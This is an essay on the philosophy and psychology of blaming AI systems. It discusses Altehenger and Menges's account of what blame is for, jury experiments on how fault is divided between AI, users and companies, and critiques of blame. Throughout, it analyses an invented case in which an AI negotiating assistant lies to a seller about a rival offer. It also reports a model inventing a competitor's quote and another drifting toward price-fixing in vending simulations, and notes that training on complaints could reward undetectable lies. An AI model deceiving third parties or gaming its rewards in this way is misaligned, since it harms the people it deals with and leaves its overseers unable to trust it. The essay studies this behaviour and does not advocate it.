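Pretence is more tempting with a language model than with a taxi, because a language model depicts a much richer character. Someone who calls a chatbot ruthless may not know herself whether she is criticising it morally, grading its performance or describing the character it depicts. One way to find out is to ask what would make her take the word back. If she would withdraw it on learning that the system had no representation of the people it harmed, she probably meant it as moral criticism. If she would keep it as long as the system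 went on getting results, she was grading its performance. If a software update that changed only the chatbot's tone of voice would change her mind, she was describing the character.

Her answer shows what she meant, but not whether it was true. People once called comets wicked and may have meant it literally. If Tesber turns out to have no desires, someone who disapproves of it has made the same sort of mistake, though she could still truly say that it is dangerous and that its designers should have known better.

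## What disapproving of AI does in everyday life

Blaming machines could be worthwhile even if no machine is blameworthy. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that it often would be. They are two of the three philosophers who defended the case against Tesber, but they don't rely on that case here. They ask what blaming people achieves, and whether blaming an AI system could achieve enough of the same things.

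In an invented example, Marta wants a second-hand piano that Owen has advertised for £900, and she tells her AI assistant to get the best price it can. Owen mentions that he needs the money for a deposit on a flat. The assistant falsely tells him that Marta has found a similar piano nearby for £600. Owen needs the sale, so he accepts £650. Marta reads the messages that evening. The example is plausible, since Claude Fable 5 made up a competitor's quote in much the same way in a simulated vending business.

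### Retribution and changing behaviour

Altehenger and Menges use "blame" to mean almost any negative reaction to what someone did, including open anger, private resentment and calmly unfriending a person online. Blame in this sense is much broader than disapproval. They discuss six functions that blame might have, and think that only the first is impossible when the target is a machine.

Altehenger and Menges reject the belief, which some people hold, that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer and that blame helps to bring this about. They also doubt that blame could harm a machine, because blame would have to cause bad experiences, frustrate a desire, set back an interest or lower the machine's quality of life. They think current and near-future systems probably have no experiences, and that it would be too anthropomorphic to assume machines generally have desires that blame frustrates.

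The point about desires is awkward for them because, with Schulte, they argued that a computer-game character that learns from players' feedback wants the feedback to be positive. A player who told it off would frustrate that desire. Developers also train many assistants on people's approval, so some assistants might want approval too, if they want anything. This weakens the claim that nobody can harm a machine by blaming it, though it doesn't justify making machines suffer.

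Blame can also change what its target does next. Altehenger and Menges described two ways this might work with a machine. It could log complaints and alert a supervisor, who would change its priorities if the complaints seemed justified, or it could learn from complaints directly after training on many examples. They saw no obstacle in principle but expected such systems only in the future. They thought machines might respond to blame better than people, who often fail to act on a lesson through weakness of will or react by blaming somebody else.

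Current assistants do respond to criticism, usually at once. If Marta tells her assistant that it lied to Owen, it will probably apologise, admit that there was no other piano and offer to draft a correction. The apology is weak evidence of learning, because an assistant that gives way whenever a user is annoyed would apologise just as readily for a lie it hadn't told. Marta could check whether hers does this by accusing it of something it didn't do.

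The improvement may not outlast the conversation either. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so her criticism affects the assistant only as part of the text it is working from. When she starts a new conversation about a sofa, the criticism will be gone unless the product has saved a note of it, and even a note would normally affect only her own assistant. To change everyone else's, the company has to collect complaints like hers and use them to train a later model. So any more permanent effect of blame on assistants depends mostly on people, who may decide not to act on it.

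A correction made in one model can also be lost in the next. Opus 4.8 avoided deception in the vending tests, but the deception returned in Fable 5. Machines may also have weakness of will, since Opus 5 drifted towards price-fixing after noting that it might be illegal.

Training on blame also has a risk. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, points out that blame gives people a reason to avoid blame, which isn't the same as a reason to treat others well. Someone might keep to the speed limit only because of the fines. A model trained on complaints could go wrong in the same way. Owen didn't complain, because he never found out, and training that penalises only the lies people notice may favour lies that are harder to detect.

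### Conversation, protest and signals

If you tell a friend that her joke was mean, she can explain herself, disagree or ask you to forgive her. Altehenger and Menges thought such a conversation was impossible with the AI systems of the time, because even their designers often couldn't say why a system had reached a particular conclusion. They added in a footnote that models like ChatGPT couldn't explain or justify their decisions either, and that it was unclear whether they could ask for forgiveness.

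Marta's assistant can give an explanation, perhaps that it gave too much weight to saving her money. It is hard to tell whether this is true, and any working notes from when it wrote to Owen would be better evidence. A friend who asks for forgiveness usually commits herself to behaving better, but an assistant that apologises tonight may have no record of the apology on Thursday.

Altehenger and Menges have another argument that doesn't depend on what machines can do. We still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, although the dead can't answer us, because these discussions help us recognise similar wrongs and avoid committing them. Marta and her brother could similarly discuss whether it is acceptable to bluff when buying a piano. This argument seems right, but it makes the assistant's part rather small, since a film character could have started the same discussion.

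Altehenger and Menges use "protest" to mean putting on record that it was not acceptable to treat someone in a certain way. The wrongdoer doesn't have to hear it, so people can protest against a dictator who never will. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. They think pedestrians can sensibly protest against that priority whether or not the car understands them.

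Protesting against the car makes sense only if it really puts something ahead of pedestrians. Nobody protests against a landslide, because it doesn't put anything ahead of them. Someone who thinks the car is like a landslide should protest to the manufacturer instead. So whether it makes sense to protest against a machine seems to depend on much the same facts as whether disapproval of it is fitting.

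Blame also shows other people what the blamer cares about, as Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas have argued. Altehenger and Menges give the example of a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects shows the other diners that she won't accept racism, and shows the neglected customers that she is on their side, even if the robot understands none of this. Altehenger and Menges expect such signals to become more important as machines take over jobs that people do.

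### Managing relationships

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is, roughly, to recognise that they have damaged your relationship and to change your attitude to them accordingly. Altehenger and Menges think this can also be useful with machines, and adapt an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If the butler, Stevens, got careless about the staff plan, his employer might give the job to somebody else. Suppose an AI system has drawn up the plan well for years, then starts neglecting it to search the internet for bargains. The household would stop relying on it and perhaps replace it. Altehenger and Menges think this serves the same purpose as blaming Stevens.

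We withdraw our trust from companies and charities as well as from people like Stevens. A critic might object that companies and charities consist of humans, but Altehenger and Menges point out that people also adjust their relationships with badly behaved pets. On Scanlon's view, an entity can be party to a relationship if it can make decisions and conform to the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. Altehenger and Menges think some AI systems can do this.

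But some of their examples are weaker than others. In one, a system that allocates donations chooses a program that turns out to be very inefficient, so users look for a better system. Anyone would also look to replace an inaccurate thermometer, so it isn't clear why this should count as blame. The staff plan is a better example because the household is responding to what the system prioritized.

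Marta might stop letting her assistant negotiate because it writes clumsy messages, or because it lied to save her £250. Only the lie should make her wonder whether it has also been dishonest with her landlord.

### From useful to justified

Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a promise to meet a friend is a pro tanto reason to leave work at five, but you should stay if a colleague has just collapsed. So Altehenger and Menges don't claim that we ought to blame machines, or even that we usually have enough reason to.

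It is normally unfair to blame the innocent, even when it would be useful. Altehenger and Menges reply that this unfairness comes largely from the harm blame does, so the objection is much weaker if a machine can't be harmed. They accept that blaming a machine would be fully appropriate only if the blame were also fitting and deserved. An assistant that wanted approval would be a problem for this reply, as for their point about retribution.

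In *Should We Blame AI?*, a podcast episode with Pamela Hieronymi about Altehenger and Menges's paper, Cokelet describes the paper's argument as a case for blaming AI whether or not AIs are blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges themselves say that whether to blame AI and whether it is blameworthy are separate questions. But some of the benefits of blame may disappear once people stop caring whether the blame is accurate. If the force of blame comes from judging that someone showed ill will or a lack of regard, as Hieronymi has argued, you can't sincerely blame a machine just because it would be convenient.

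For example, Altehenger and Menges say that blame can signal a person's values because it is nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. The diner's objection is informative because she really is appalled by how the waiter behaves. If people made a policy of blaming robots to display their values, observers would soon learn to ignore the blame. So at least this benefit depends on most people blaming machines only when they think the machines have done something bad.

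In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr worries that blaming AI protects the people who make it. If we treat a system as a moral agent, we forget that it is a tool and that its builders have their own interests, often commercial ones. On this view, makers can escape blame more easily when people think of their products as human. Wasserziehr thinks much of the vocabulary of AI encourages people to think this way, including "assistant", "companion" and even "machine learning".

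Altehenger and Menges consider a similar objection and agree that it can outweigh the reasons for blaming the machine, so sometimes we should blame only the company. But they point out that in some cases no one else is blameworthy, so blaming the machine lets nobody off. In others, the culprit may be unknown or out of reach when a victim needs support.

These replies show that blaming machines isn't always a mistake, but they don't show how often people who blame a machine overlook its maker. Several experiments bear on that question.

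### What happens to the machine's share

In the newest of these experiments, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI had contributed to an unintended harm. The stories involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and some deleted business data. The jurors first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

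Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the system some of the fault in at least one. Jurors did this most often when the company had also contributed to the harm. They gave the system a share of the fault in about 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan.

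Three jurors who made identical judgments about the manuscript at first then disagreed about what to do with the system's 15%.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division (all three jurors) | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

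Juror A gave the system's whole share to the company. Juror B divided it among the others in proportion to the shares they already had. Juror C reduced the company's share and gave the victim an extra 15 points. If the company should absorb the system's whole share, as in juror A's judgment, then 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system (73%) gave too much to the victim or the user. If juror B's method is fair, 26 of 95 did (27%).

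The lower figure is more informative, because the higher one counts juror B's even-handed answer as a failure to blame the company enough. But both figures suggest that jurors hadn't simply been giving the system blame that would otherwise have gone to the company. If they had, they should usually have shifted that blame back to the company once they could no longer blame the system.

The experiment can't show this conclusively. The same people answered both times, always in the same order, and nobody judged the stories without the system from the start. Some jurors may have changed their minds just because they thought about the case again. The percentages also had to add up to 100, so a juror couldn't give the system a share without reducing somebody else's.

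The jurors' comments suggest that people divide blame between the system and the company in different ways. One juror gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the data, and put no separate blame on the company because it hadn't been directly involved. Wasserziehr fears exactly this. Another blamed the system less because it was up to the company to teach it better. Jurors who thought that the AI systems they use can plan or feel were hardly more inclined to blame the system in the story. That counts a little against the idea that humanising machines leads people to blame them, although four questions at the end of a survey are a crude measure.

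A later part of the experiment is relevant to the difference between useful and true blame. Nguyen and colleagues told some jurors about legal rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to who pays. Under one such rule, a victim who is at least half to blame gets nothing. After learning this, one juror lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. But jurors rarely crossed such a threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 by jurors who had learned only about rules without thresholds. Those who crossed one and explained why mostly cited new arguments or assumptions about the case, not the victim's compensation. Even people who may have wanted a particular result seem to have thought they needed facts to support it.

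### Who chose the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided the problem of fixed totals by having participants rate each party separately, from 0 to 100. Their five studies, with British and American participants, all involved a person and an AI system whose decisions lead to the hacking of bank accounts. In one study, about 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed in how much the user had decided.

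| Version | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides both to get money and to hack the accounts | 49 | 73 |

Who had chosen to hack the accounts mattered a lot, but who had wanted the money hardly mattered. Ratings of who caused the losses followed the same pattern.

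Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated that person's blame at about 94 on average, 20 points higher than the AI's for the same decision. So people will blame a machine quite severely, but they still seem to hold a person to a higher standard.

The next study added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had failed to run security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants judged the user less severely than in the earlier study, but judged the AI about the same. In the other version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had run the tests but ignored the results. Participants rated the developer's causal role and blame about equally in both versions, even though the AI made the harmful decision itself only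 in the first.

This is some evidence against the worry that a machine's own decisions take blame away from its developer. If they did, we would expect the developer to have received less blame when the AI chose to hack the accounts. But the developer's misconduct also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's choice.

Users seem to get less blame when an AI is described as several parts. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, even though the user had behaved the same way in both cases. A company could presumably make its customers feel better about a purchase in the same way, by telling them that a "planning agent" and a "negotiation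 agent" had handled it.

### Earlier experiments

Older studies also found that using a machine can relieve people of some responsibility. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant was either active or inactive. The assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, the driver's average rating was 28 points lower with the assistant active than with it inactive, and the assistant's was 47 points higher, although most participants described the assistant as a tool. The assistant got much more credit when the driver avoided a crash.

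In a follow-up with 194 people, the driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points when the warning device had no AI, but the drop was not statistically significant. A drop of that size makes the evidence that only AI takes responsibility away from drivers weaker than it first appears.

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), told 347 people about a farm robot that uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot more if it had the concepts of pollution and human health and could form hypotheses about what people think. Giving it something like emotions as well made no detectable difference. Véliz and Shoemaker may be right about other things, but these participants didn't seem to require emotions before blaming a machine.

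Kneer and Stuart also concluded that people shift blame from the company that uses a robot to the robot when the robot is more capable. But the difference in blame for the company narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants did think the company had acted more wrongly if it used the least capable robot, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were excusing the company in the other cases, because it is worse to put a robot with no concept of human health in charge of fertiliser.

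### Doing without blame

Gogoshin thinks that both sides of the debate about machines overrate blame. In Gogoshin's view, we hold people responsible mainly to encourage responsible behaviour and to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. Blame can fail to do either, because people may hide their mistakes or stop caring, and many wrongdoers can't afford to make amends.

The philosopher Bruce Waller supplies the main examples. Toyota once punished assembly-line workers for mistakes, so the workers hid small problems until they grew large. The company later began to value reports of problems and to look for causes in the system instead of firing individuals, and its cars became famously reliable. Air traffic control made a similar change, and errors then fell dramatically. Gogoshin argues that if blame among people is often harmful, we don't lose much by being unable to blame machines.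 It would be better if everyone with a stake in a system had a say before it is deployed, knowing how often it fails and whether its job is worth doing.

This is good advice for the company that makes Marta's assistant. If it punishes the engineer who first notices that the assistant lies, it may not hear about the next problem. But Toyota wanted to find its defects, whereas a company whose assistant saves customers money by lying to strangers may be content with how it works. Disapproval from outside could make that company look for problems. Gogoshin's evidence also mostly concerns open blame and punishment. You can conclude that an assistant is dishonest, and stop using it to negotiate, without shaming anybody.

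### Marta, Owen and the piano

The assistant's message to Owen was dishonest if the assistant internally represented that there was no other piano and wrote the message to make him think there was one. It was also ruthless in a small way if the assistant took in what Owen had said about his deposit and gave it no weight. It wasn't selfish, since Marta kept the money.

One message doesn't show that the assistant has a dishonest character. Marta could test it by giving it different instructions and having it negotiate with her brother, who would pretend to be a seller. If it stops lying when she tells it to be honest, she has a fairly simple solution, though she may wonder why she had to ask. If it goes on lying, she shouldn't let it write to strangers. Either way, demanding that it feel sorry is pointless, but she can still ask it to draft the correction Owen needs.

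Someone who thinks the assistant has no desires will say that it merely produced a false sentence. She would probably also stop using it to negotiate, but the disagreement still affects what else we should expect from it. If the false sentence was an isolated error, a rule against inventing rival offers might be enough. But if the assistant gives no weight to the other side's losses, we should expect other tricks that the rule wouldn't prevent, such as hiding a crack in a table that it is selling for Marta.

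Marta asked the assistant to get a good price and didn't ask it to lie. If people judge her as they judged the user who asked only for money, they will blame her less than the assistant, although selling a piano is very different from bank fraud. She may have been careless if she already knew that such assistants bluff. But what she does that evening shows more about her than her instruction did. If she says nothing and keeps the £250, she is knowingly profiting from a lie, and Owen could fittingly resent her for it. She should tell him the truth and offer to agree on a new price. If she had told the assistant to invent another offer, she would have been dishonest from the start, even if the assistant had chosen every word.

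Our judgment of the company should depend on what it did and knew. Suppose it trained the assistant on thousands of simulated sales and rewarded it for every pound saved, without penalising lies. If nobody checked how the assistant was saving so much, the company was negligent. If its managers read messages like the one to Owen and kept quiet because customers were pleased, they were dishonest too, on a far larger scale than Marta. In both cases the company should change what it rewards, test the assistant on sellers as well as buyers, and tell its customers what has been happening. If it had tested the assistant carefully and acted on the first complaint, it would deserve much less disapproval, but it would still have to fix the problem.

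These judgments don't have to add up to 100. Owen can think the assistant dishonest without thinking any better of Marta or the company. His £250 is different, because he should get it back only once and the assistant has no money. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim recover full compensation from either the company or the user when both have been careless with generative AI. That would help Owen if Marta had already spent her savings, but not if a jury decided he should have asked to see the other advertisement.
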